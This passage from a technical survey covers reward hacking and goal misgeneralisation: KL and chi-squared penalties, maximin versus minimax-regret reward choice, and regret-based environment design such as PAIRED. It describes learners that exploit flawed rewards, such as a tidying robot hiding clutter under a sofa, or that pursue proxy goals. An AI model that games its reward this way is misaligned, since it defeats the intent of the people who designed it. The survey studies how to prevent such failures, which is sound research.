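With a heavy-tailed reward, $Z_r$ is infinite and the learner has no best response, because for any policy, another scores higher. The outcome then depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think failure is likely when designers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. In their toy model, the learner can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward and how extreme its exploits are. Once the reward is large, the learner gains most by making rare exploits more extreme and letting quality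 fall.

Kwa and colleagues find a related problem for a learner that, like a quantilizer, keeps only responses scoring above a threshold. If the error in the score is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average utility back to the base model's level. A quantilizer that samples from a very small top fraction therefore keeps its bound on damage but loses its advantage over the base model.

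Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise utility without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. Without independence, this result can fail. In one of their examples, utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward has random errors only for responses with utility between −1 and 1. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility, but the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for high scores brings average utility back to zero.

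Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. This suggests that heavy tails were not a problem for these models, but the search covered very few of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Earlier research found that optimising small reward models too hard lowers true quality, and Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on quality.

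### Bounded rewards and the chi-squared penalty

Bounding the reward at $B$ removes the heavy tail. A response with a probability of 0.001% can then add at most $0.00001B$ to the average, however large its original score. But the bound can introduce an error, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. If the designer clips its rewards, the agent has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. The bound must also be small compared with $\beta$. The flawed judge in the previous section had bounded scores, but $\beta$ was too small for the bound to give any protection.

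Another remedy is to change the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues propose the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio between the new and old probabilities and subtracts 1:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{base}}}\right]-1.$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it penalises a huge increase in a rare response's probability much less than the chi-squared divergence does. With the KL divergence limited to 1, the one-in-a-million exploit can reach a probability of 9.5%, compared with only 0.1% when the chi-squared divergence is limited to 1. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 between the two rows, while the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to 100 million.

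More generally, changing the policy can shift the average error by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error under the base policy. A small chi-squared divergence therefore rules out the failure if the variance is finite. Only some heavy-tailed errors have finite variance. If the probability of an error larger than $t$ is $t^{-1.5}$, for example, the variance is infinite, and the learner can again raise its reward while the divergence goes to zero.

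Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence to bound the true reward. Let $\kappa$ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy. Let $g$ and $G$ be the new policy's gains over the base policy in proxy and true reward, each in standard deviations. Then

$$G\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(g-\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, any policy with a proxy gain above 0.6 is certain to beat the base policy on the true reward. A proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. The bound requires finite variances and a policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does. The designer also has to know the correlation, which depends on the true reward.

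In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to occupancy measures instead of the action probabilities in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy had similar action probabilities, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to give a bound like theirs. For a language model that writes a single response, the two approaches are equivalent. Kwa and colleagues point out that switching to occupancy measures does not remove the weakness of KL divergence under heavy tails.

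The table gives the median true reward in five tasks, with higher numbers being better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Best action penalty | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
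| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action penalty | not tested |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Occupancy penalties prevented reward hacking in every task where they were tested, while action penalties did not really improve on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Chi-squared divergence gave the best result in every task except the pandemic one, where KL divergence did better. These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer normally can't observe.

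### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but make the policy robust instead of the reward. For each policy, an imagined adversary picks the worst reward with a given correlation to the proxy, and training improves the policy's result under that reward. The policy therefore moves first and the reward second, the reverse of reward design. The adversary's best choice has a formula, which leads to the guarantee

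$$G\;\ge\;\kappa g-\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

In the example above, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to 0.46. But both bounds are positive in exactly the same cases, so the new one can't be used to show that any additional policies are better than the base policy.

Liu and colleagues report that their method achieves better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, with competitive true rewards. The worst-case comparison favours their method because it trains for that measure. The comparison also leaves out runs that reach situations the reference policy never visits. In those situations the adversary could make the reward arbitrarily low, and exploits may well lie there. Liu and colleagues chose the assumed correlation by searching for the best worst-case return, which gave 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. If the real correlation is lower than the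 assumed one, the guarantee fails.

### What the learner gives up

A penalty for moving away from the reference policy restricts good behaviour as much as bad. If the base model gives an excellent answer once in a million responses, a $B/\beta$ of 5 also caps the learner's probability of giving that answer at about 0.00015.

The tidying robot shows how the designer must balance the two. Suppose its reference policy tidies honestly 1% of the time, carelessly about 99% of the time, and pushes everything under the sofa once in a million attempts. Reward A gives 8 for honest tidying, 5 for careless tidying and 10 for the exploit, so $B$ is 10. The true scores are 8, 5 and −10, respectively.

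| $B/\beta$ | Honest | Careless | Exploit | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 1% | 99% | 0.0001% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 4% | 96% | 0.001% | 5.1 |
| 14 | 40% | 60% | 0.07% | 6.2 |
| 25 | 93% | 5% | 1.4% | 7.6 |
| 50 | 31% | 0% | 69% | −4.4 |

At 5, the cap rules out frequent exploits, but the robot hardly improves. The best result in the table comes at 25, where the cap guarantees nothing. A designer could safely choose 25 only if she knew how rare the exploit was. If the reference policy instead used the sofa once in a thousand attempts, the robot would use it 93% of the time at 25.

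How much improvement the learner loses by staying close also depends on how far the best policies are from the reference policy. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, the best penalised policies achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 21% in the pandemic task.

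## Should the designer maximise the worst outcome or minimise regret?

The tidying robot's designer could safely weaken the penalty only if she knew how often the reference policy used the sofa. Like her, many designers know what they want but not which learner they will get. A designer who can put a probability on each possible learner can choose the reward with the best average result. Otherwise she needs another rule, and statisticians have proposed two. She can pick the reward whose worst result is best (maximin), or the reward whose largest shortfall from the best available result is smallest (minimax regret).

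### The two criteria

Let $\Theta$ be the set of learners that the designer considers possible. Each learner $\theta$ has its own policy set $\Pi_\theta$, and $V(r,\theta)$ is the designer's pessimistic value when that learner best-responds to the reward $r$. Maximin, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, solves

$$\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\;V(r,\theta).$$

Minimax regret first sets a benchmark $B(\theta)$, the best result available with learner $\theta$, and then solves

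$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\bigl[B(\theta)-V(r,\theta)\bigr].$$

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, called the difference in brackets a loss because he found the word "regret" too emotional. The two criteria always agree if the benchmark is the same for every learner, so they can disagree only when the designer can achieve more with some learners than with others.

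Suppose a designer has two rewards, a detailed one that scores many aspects of the work and a coarse one that scores only a few. The detailed reward gets better work from an honest learner but leaves more room for an exploit. The designer doesn't know whether her learner has an exploit.

| Reward | Payoff without exploit | Payoff with exploit | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
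| Detailed | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Coarse | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Maximin picks the coarse reward, because its worst payoff is 5 and the detailed reward's is 3. Minimax regret picks the detailed reward. The best available payoff is 10 without the exploit and 5 with it, so the detailed reward falls short by at most 2, when the exploit exists, and the coarse reward by at most 4, when it doesn't.

### Regret compared with what?

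The table compares each reward with the best reward for that learner. A designer could also compare it with the best policy that the learner could have followed:

$$B_{\text{reward}}(\theta)=\max_{r'\in\mathcal{R}}V(r',\theta),\qquad B_{\text{policy}}(\theta)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_\theta}J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

The policy benchmark is at least as high as the reward benchmark, because every reward leads the learner to one of its own policies. The gap between them is what the designer would lose even if she knew the learner, since her sensors may not let her reward exactly what she wants. Regret against the best reward measures only the loss from not knowing the learner.

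*Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2024) uses the best-reward benchmark. The principal knows the agent's possible actions and what each tends to produce, but she knows only a set of possible costs for those actions. Her regret is the shortfall from the profit she would make with the best contract for the agent's actual costs. If no cost can vary by more than $\delta$, on a scale of 0 to 1, a single fixed contract can keep her regret to the order of $\sqrt\delta$, so data that narrow the costs to a quarter of their earlier range halve the bound. The contract does this by giving the agent a share of her profit, as in the contracts for approximate best responses described earlier. Randomising or offering a menu of contracts lowers her regret considerably in some problems, but in others she still can't improve on the order of $\sqrt\delta$.

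*Robust Capital Budgeting* (2026) uses a best-policy benchmark. A company's headquarters offers a manager a contract without knowing how productive a project is or how much the manager privately gains from investing. The headquarters' regret is how far its profit falls short of what it would earn if it knew the project's productivity and chose the investment itself.

In research on repeated contracts, "minimax regret" has another meaning. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) uses it for the total loss over $T$ rounds while a principal learns how agents respond. With two possible outcomes, this loss grows roughly like $T^{2/3}$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but a designer who commits to one reward has no later rounds in which to recover.

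### When one hopeless case decides everything

Suppose the designer adds a third possible learner, which does severe damage under any reward. The detailed reward yields −19 with it and the coarse reward −20. The maximin choice now switches to the detailed reward because of that one-point difference, and would do so even if the detailed reward yielded nothing with the other two learners. With the third learner, regret against the best reward is 0 for the detailed reward and 1 for the coarse one, so minimax regret still depends on the learners for whom the choice of reward matters.

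The standard defence of regret is that worst-case profit doesn't distinguish a correct decision to avoid a bad project from a costly failure to invest in a good one, as *Robust Capital Budgeting* points out. Researchers who generate training levels for learners use regret for a similar reason. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) notes that an adversary that minimises the learner's score tends to choose impossible levels.

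The defence depends on the benchmark, however. If the third learner is incapable, its best policy is also poor, and its regret is small under either benchmark. But if it could have followed a policy worth 10 and no available reward would make it do so, its regret against the best policy is 29 or 30. That is far more than the other learners' regret, so the third learner again determines the choice of reward. A designer who wants to set aside learners she can't influence should measure regret against the best available reward instead of the best policy.

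Maximin can also make evidence useless. Savage describes someone whose ladder may be defective. Replacing it has a payoff of −1. Using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective, because the owner is injured. Under maximin, the owner replaces the ladder no matter how strongly tests suggest that it is sound.

A designer who can test her learner for the exploit has the same problem. Suppose she can use the test to choose between the detailed and coarse rewards, and it is right 95% of the time whether or not the learner has the exploit. If she follows it, she averages 9.8 without the exploit and 4.9 with it. Under maximin she ignores the test and chooses the coarse reward, which guarantees 5. Under minimax regret she follows the test, because her largest expected regret is then only 0.2. Savage found minimax regret most acceptable when the largest regret it allowed was small,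 and he thought cheap observations often made this possible.

### A reward that nobody chooses

Now suppose the designer still considers only the original two learners but adds a third reward. This narrow reward is tailored to the learner with the exploit, and yields 9 with that learner and 0 with the other. It raises the best available payoff with that learner from 5 to 9, which changes the regrets.

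| Reward | Regret without exploit | Regret with exploit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Coarse | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Narrow | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Adding the narrow reward changes the minimax-regret choice from the detailed reward to the coarse one, even though the payoffs of those two rewards stay the same and the narrow reward has the largest regret of all. The maximin choice is the coarse reward with or without the narrow one.

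The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret on these grounds. Savage compared the switch to a customer who orders duck instead of chicken after hearing that the butcher also has goose. Savage agreed that this would be absurd if the rule claimed to find the best option, but he defended it as a rule of thumb for cases where nobody can say what is best. He also pointed out that a committee might reasonably behave this way. Suppose one engineer is sure that the learner has no exploit and another is sure that it has one. When only the detailed and coarse rewards are available, the second engineer gives up only 2 by accepting the detailed one. Adding the narrow reward raises that loss to 6, so the coarse reward, under which each engineer gives up 4, becomes a fairer compromise. Savage later turned against the whole approach and, in a preface written in 1971, listed minimax rules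 among the ill-founded methods of statistics.

The objection is serious for reward design because a designer can always create another reward by adding a sensor or changing a weight. If the new reward does better with some learner than every existing reward, it raises the benchmark for that learner and may reverse the designer's choice between rewards already compared. Otherwise, those comparisons stay the same. In *Bridging Utility Maximization and Regret Minimization*, Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014) show that adding an option does not change the regrets of the others if one of them does at least as well in every case and better in some. They also prove that a chooser can discard such options before or after minimising regret and reach the same final set.

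If regret is measured against the best policy each learner could follow, the choice no longer depends on which other rewards are on the list, but it does depend on which policies are possible. Suppose both learners could follow a policy worth 10. The largest regret is then 7 for the detailed reward and 5 for the coarse one, whether or not the narrow reward exists. If the learner without the exploit could also follow a policy worth 14 that no available reward induces, the largest regret stays at 7 for the detailed reward but rises to 8 for the coarse one, so minimising the largest regret now favours the detailed reward. The designer would therefore have to know about good policies that her learner will never follow.

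Maximin avoids both problems. Like minimax regret, though, it depends on the list of learners, so the coarse reward guarantees 5 only against the two learners in the table.

The designer may choose better with even rough probabilities than with either criterion. With all three rewards available, the detailed reward has the highest average if the exploit's probability is below 62.5%, and the narrow reward does if it is above. The coarse reward, which is the choice under both criteria, never has the highest average. She could also randomise, choosing the detailed reward with probability 62.5% and the narrow one otherwise. She would then average 6.25 without the exploit and 5.25 with it, which beats the coarse reward in both cases. Savage allows such randomising, and with it the coarse reward would no longer be the choice under either criterion. A designer who will deploy only one system may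 still prefer a certain 5 to a gamble between 3 and 9.

### Half of the best possible surplus

When learners differ enormously in ability, both maximin and ordinary regret can fail to distinguish between the options, but a guarantee stated as a ratio may still do so. *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain Under Incomplete Information* (Hurwicz and Shapiro, 1977) studies a landlord who announces how much of each possible output $y$ a worker may keep. The worker then decides how much to produce. The landlord can't observe effort and doesn't know how burdensome production is for the worker.

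Suppose that producing $y$ costs the worker $y^2/(2k)$, where $k$ measures ability. A worker who keeps a share $s$ maximises $sy-y^2/(2k)$ and therefore produces $sk$. The landlord keeps $s(1-s)k$. The first-best surplus, meaning the largest possible excess of output over cost, is $k/2$, which the worker would create by producing $k$. The landlord's fraction of it is

$$\frac{s(1-s)k}{k/2}=2s(1-s).$$

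This is largest at $s=1/2$, where it equals one half. An equal split therefore secures half of the first-best surplus for every $k$, even though the landlord knows nothing about $k$.

Maximin cannot rank the rewards, because a worker with a tiny $k$ produces almost nothing under any of them, so every reward has a worst case of zero. Ordinary regret against the first-best surplus cannot rank fixed shares either, because the shortfall under any fixed share is at least $k/4$, which grows without limit as $k$ increases. Hurwicz and Shapiro therefore adapt Savage's idea by using the ratio of the designer's payoff to the first-best surplus instead of the difference, and choose the reward with the highest guaranteed ratio. In the published version (1978), they call the equal split the "maximin (regret) solution".

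Their benchmark is the most the landlord could earn with a reward designed for a known worker. In this problem it equals the first-best surplus, so the best-reward and best-policy benchmarks are the same. A landlord who knew $k$ could pay slightly more than $k/2$ for an output of $k$ and nothing for less, keeping almost all the surplus.

Hurwicz and Shapiro also prove that no other reward guarantees as much. The proof is short for a smooth reward $p(y)$ that pays nothing for no output and makes every positive output some worker's unique choice. A worker who chooses $y$ equates the marginal reward with the marginal cost, so $p'(y)=y/k$. Substituting for $k$ turns the requirement that the landlord get at least $k/4$ into

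$$p'(y)\left(1-\frac{p(y)}{y}\right)\ge\frac14\qquad\text{for every } y>0.$$

Here $p'(y)$ is the share that the worker keeps of the last unit, and $p(y)/y$ is the share of the whole output. The product $x(1-x)$ never exceeds $1/4$ and reaches it only at $x=1/2$. If the marginal share were below the average share, the left side would be less than $p'(y)(1-p'(y))$ and so less than $1/4$. The marginal share is therefore never below the average share, so the average share never falls as output grows. At very small outputs the two shares agree, so both must be one half. At very large outputs the average share must level off, because it can't exceed 1. The marginal share then comes arbitrarily close to it, so the limit must also be one half. Since the average share never falls and is one half at both extremes, it is one half throughout. Hurwicz and Shapiro extend the result to rewards with kinks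 and jumps.

The result relies on the landlord knowing the general shape of the worker's costs. It still holds if the possible costs include other curves whose marginal cost starts at zero and rises at a rate that never slows. Outside that class, the equal split may guarantee nothing. Suppose a worker's first unit is free and each of the next thousand costs 0.6. Under an equal split the worker stops after the first unit and the landlord gets 0.5, while the first-best surplus is at least 401. Adding more units that cost 0.6 drives the landlord's fraction of that surplus towards zero.

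Extra knowledge can also make the equal split a poor choice. If the landlord knows an upper or lower limit on $k$, another reward does at least as well with every worker within that limit and better with some. If costs rise with the cube of output instead of the square, the best fixed share for the worker is one third.

In all these cases the landlord knows what the worker can do and is unsure only of the cost. Later research, surveyed in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026), also covers contracts for agents whose possible actions are unknown.

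## Can adversarially chosen training environments rule out the wrong goal?

A designer chooses both the reward and the levels a learner trains on, such as particular mazes or rooms. A poor choice of levels can leave the learner with the wrong goal even if the reward is exactly right.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe a mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. In nearly every training maze the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that always runs to the corner earns almost as much as one that looks for the cheese. If the cheese is later placed elsewhere, the mouse runs to the corner just as skilfully and misses it, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal but not a proxy reward, because the mouse is rewarded only for finding the cheese.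 The mouse can learn this proxy goal because the training mazes rarely distinguish it from the true one.

Training on mazes with the cheese elsewhere would correct the mouse, but the designer may not know that these mazes matter. She can instead have a program search for levels on which the learner does badly. In that case, she commits to both a reward and a procedure for choosing levels before training starts.

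### Adversaries that build impossible levels

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this approach unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls and the goal. A procedure sets the parameters to make a level, trains the learner on it, and uses the learner's current policy to choose the next levels.

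The simplest procedure, domain randomisation, draws the parameters at random, regardless of the policy. Randomly placed blocks rarely form long corridors, so the learner gets little practice at real mazes. An adversary can instead pick the levels where the learner's return is lowest. The surest way to do this is to wall off the goal, but then every policy earns zero and the learner has nothing to learn from. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran such an adversary on the mouse mazes, about 80% of the levels it stored were unsolvable in most runs, compared with about 18% of random mazes with the cheese in the corner. Dennis and colleagues saw the same problem with a simulated hopping robot. Once the adversary could push on the robot's joints at full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

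The remedy is an adversary that maximises regret, measured here against the best policy for the same level. An unsolvable level has no regret, because the best policy fails on it too.

Minimising the largest regret can also select a better policy than maximising average return. In one of Dennis and colleagues' examples, a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 on each of five levels. Five others each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, a different level for each policy. If levels are chosen uniformly at random, each of these five policies averages 80, so average return favours a policy that fails on one level. But each of the five has a largest regret of 100, compared with 25 for the policy that succeeds on every level.

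Minimising the largest regret provably selects a policy that succeeds on every solvable level if such a policy exists and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of scores within either group. Under these conditions, the regret of a policy that succeeds on every solvable level is always smaller than the gap, while a policy that fails a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap on that level.

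### How PAIRED works

The best policy for each level is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains a second learner to stand in for it. The protagonist is the learner that the designer intends to use, the antagonist is the second learner, and the adversary is a network that builds levels. Each round of training has four steps:

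1. The adversary builds a level. In the maze experiments it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the adversary and the antagonist to raise this number, and the protagonist to lower it.

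The adversary gets no reward for an unsolvable maze, because both learners score zero. It gets the most for the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. In these mazes, a learner that reaches the goal at step $M$ of a possible $T$ scores $1-0.9M/T$. With a limit of 250 steps and a protagonist that fails, the estimated regret is 0.91 if the antagonist takes 25 steps and 0.55 if it takes 125. Once the protagonist masters the easy mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones.

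Dennis and colleagues analyse training that reaches a Nash equilibrium, where none of the three players (the protagonist, the antagonist and the adversary) can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. Their stronger result also assumes coordination, meaning that the adversary and the antagonist could not gain by changing together. The two then act as a single player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist. By the minimax theorem, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible maximum regret.

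Without coordination, the result is weaker. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so its regret against the antagonist can't be positive at equilibrium. No single level can give positive regret either, because the adversary would switch to that level. The protagonist therefore does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, but it may still perform poorly if the antagonist does.

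The mouse example shows that the protagonist can have the wrong goal at equilibrium. Suppose both learners always run to the corner and the adversary always puts the cheese there. Neither learner can improve on those mazes, and if the adversary moved the cheese, both would miss it and the regret would still be zero. This is therefore an equilibrium. Coordination between the adversary and the antagonist rules it out, because the adversary could move the cheese at the same time as the antagonist learned to fetch it, which would make the regret positive.

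PAIRED did better than the alternatives on human-designed mazes that the learners had never seen. Its protagonists solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and another difficult maze in 18%. Learners trained against a return-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained on random levels solved neither. Dennis and colleagues also tried versions in which whichever learner was currently best served as the antagonist, which prevents coordination. These did worse, as the theory would suggest.

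### Replaying and editing levels

PAIRED's adversary can gain reward from accidental differences between the two learners. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that in a car-racing game the adversary often built simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. They turned to Prioritized Level Replay, which generates levels at random instead of learning to build them, scores them and stores the highest-scoring ones. In each round, the learner either tries a new random level or replays a stored one.

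The original method trained the learner on both random and replayed levels. Jiang and colleagues prove that training on the random levels weakens the guarantee. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share $p$ of training uses levels that maximise regret, then at equilibrium the learner's largest regret is within $2(1-p)$ of the smallest possible. This bound is 0.2 at $p=0.9$, but at $p=0.5$ it is 1, which guarantees nothing. Their robust version therefore uses random levels only to estimate regret and trains only on replayed ones. Although this discards training data, the learners did better on unfamiliar mazes and race tracks.

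A later method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the replayed levels, such as adding or removing a wall, and stores the edited levels that score highly. It can therefore produce many levels of a rare kind after finding one.

Both methods need an estimate of regret because, as *TRACED* (2025) explains, the best policy is unknown in complex environments. One common estimate is the highest return the learner has achieved on a level minus the return it is now predicted to get. Another averages the amounts by which the learner's results exceed its predictions.

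### Two theorems about proxy goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training for average return can leave the learner with a proxy goal, while training for minimax regret can't. Let $J(\pi,\ell)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ on level $\ell$ under the true goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The regret against the best policy for that level is

$$G(\pi,\ell)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\ell)-J(\pi,\ell).$$

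A level is revealing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal has regret greater than $C$ there. It is non-revealing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. The theorems assume that every level is one or the other. Revealing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels.

The first theorem concerns a learner whose average training return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, this learner could have a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly everywhere and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best average return in deployment. This policy loses nothing on non-revealing levels and at most 1 on each revealing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. For example, if 0.1% of training mazes and 90% of later mazes are revealing and $C$ is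 0.8, the mouse loses at most 0.001 on average in training and more than 0.72 afterwards. The theorem shows only that such a policy can meet the training criterion. Whether the learner ends up with it depends on which goals it picks up most easily.

The second theorem shows that if a policy's largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under every distribution of levels.

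The proof is short. The learner can see which level it is in, so one policy could do in each level whatever is best there. That policy has no regret anywhere, so the smallest possible value of the largest regret is zero. For any distribution of levels $D$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\ell\sim D}[G(\pi,\ell)]\;\le\;\max_{\ell}G(\pi,\ell)\;\le\;\min_{\pi'}\max_{\ell}G(\pi',\ell)+\varepsilon\;=\;\varepsilon.$$

The policy that is best in every level also has the best average return under $D$, so the left-hand side equals how far $\pi$'s average return falls below it.

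The proof doesn't refer to the proxy goal, so one condition on regret covers every wrong goal the learner might acquire, and the designer doesn't have to know which ones those are. If the adversary only finds levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the largest, the bound becomes $\varepsilon+\eta$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that if a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every distribution, its largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible.

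The same $\varepsilon$ is much harder to achieve in the second theorem because it must hold in every level, not just on average. Suppose a revealing maze makes up one in 100,000 training levels. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.01 there, a designer who trains for average return would need an average error of at most one ten-millionth. An earlier section described the same weakness in average errors in a reward. If an adversary can find rare levels, it helps by making them common in training.

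### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of small maze. They varied the share of randomly supplied levels that were revealing from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. After training, they measured the learner's return on revealing levels.

| World | Proxy goal | Revealing levels | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the top left corner | Cheese usually elsewhere | About 10% |
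| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | Cheese usually apart from the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

In the third environment, each chest takes one key to open and only chests earn a reward. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so a learner that gathers every key does well. When keys are plentiful, gathering them all wastes time.

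Learners trained on random levels had the wrong goal at shares below those in the last column. They still did well on non-revealing levels, but on revealing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or hoarded keys. Longer training helped only a little. In the dish world, 1.5 billion steps of random sampling achieved less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

The regret-based methods were robust replay and ACCEL. Each ran once with an estimate of regret based on the best return so far and once with the exact regret, which a graph algorithm can compute in worlds this small. In the corner world, all four versions produced mice that found the cheese when 1% of levels were revealing, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret worked well in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. The methods succeeded by replaying revealing levels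 far more often than random sampling would have produced them. Each training run took about twice as long as one with random sampling.

Replay with estimated regret was generally the least robust of these methods, but the worst single result came from ACCEL in the keys-and-chests world, where it did worse than random sampling when it used estimated regret. Chests are scarce on the revealing levels there, so a learner seldom gets a high return by luck. The best return so far, which the estimate relies on, is then well below what is possible, and these levels appear to have little regret. The adversary therefore chooses other levels more often, and ACCEL makes more of those by editing them. The problem does not occur with exact regret.

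The thresholds in the table depend on details of the design. In the dish world, the learner's input showed the position of the dish in six separate layers and the cheese in only one, which made the dish the easier goal to learn. With one layer for each, even random sampling worked fairly well at small shares. Adding dish layers made random sampling much worse but hardly affected the regret-based methods. The comparison between methods is therefore better evidence than any single percentage.

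### When regret cannot be reduced

The proof of the second theorem assumes that the learner can see which level it is in. If two levels look alike but call for different actions, no policy can be best in both, so some regret is unavoidable. Beukman and colleagues show that an adversary may then keep choosing such levels, a problem they call regret stagnation.

In one example, the learner faces two T-shaped mazes that it can't tell apart. It has to turn left in one and right in the other, and the reward is 1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one. The best it can do is guess, for an average reward of 0. The best policy for either maze gets 1, so the learner's regret is 1 in both. The reward in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, so the learner's regret there never exceeds 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will therefore choose the T-mazes forever, even though the learner has nothing left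 to learn from them.

A learner that guesses in the T-mazes still satisfies minimax regret if it can't solve any ordinary maze, or if it runs to the corner in every one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their second theorem to this setting by adding a term to the bound, equal to the smallest achievable maximum regret minus the smallest regret achievable on the deployment levels. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes that one policy could solve perfectly, this term is 1 minus 0. Because the return never exceeds 0.9, a bound of 1 guarantees nothing.

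Beukman and colleagues refine the objective by solving a series of games, starting with the usual minimax regret game. They then fix the learner's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary chose, remove those levels, and minimise the largest regret over the rest. They repeat this until no levels remain. Each round keeps the regret on earlier levels unchanged and never raises the largest regret on the others. In the example, the learner first learns to guess in the T-mazes and then trains on ordinary mazes.

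The ReMiDi algorithm did much better than robust replay in a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. Pulling the correct lever pays 1 and pulling any other pays −1. In some levels the learner can see which lever is correct, and in others it can't and the payoffs are ten times larger. Because the learner can only guess when the answer is hidden, its regret in those levels is at least about 19.7, compared with at most 2 when the answer is visible. Robust replay trained almost entirely on levels with hidden answers, and its learner then failed even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's learner did equally well when the answer was hidden and always pulled the correct lever when it was visible.

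The algorithm has to know whether a sequence of observations and actions could have occurred in earlier levels, which is hard to determine in complex environments. Beukman and colleagues also designed their experiments to produce stagnation, and say it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They attribute this partly to current estimates of regret, which are too inaccurate for the adversary to settle on the worst levels. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common.

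### Better regret estimates

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve those estimates. It studies mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the learner can walk around the door, and only a few require the key. The older estimates tend to miss these few. One gives high scores when the learner does better than predicted, but on hard levels the learner usually does worse. The other can't reflect how much return is possible until the learner has succeeded at least once.

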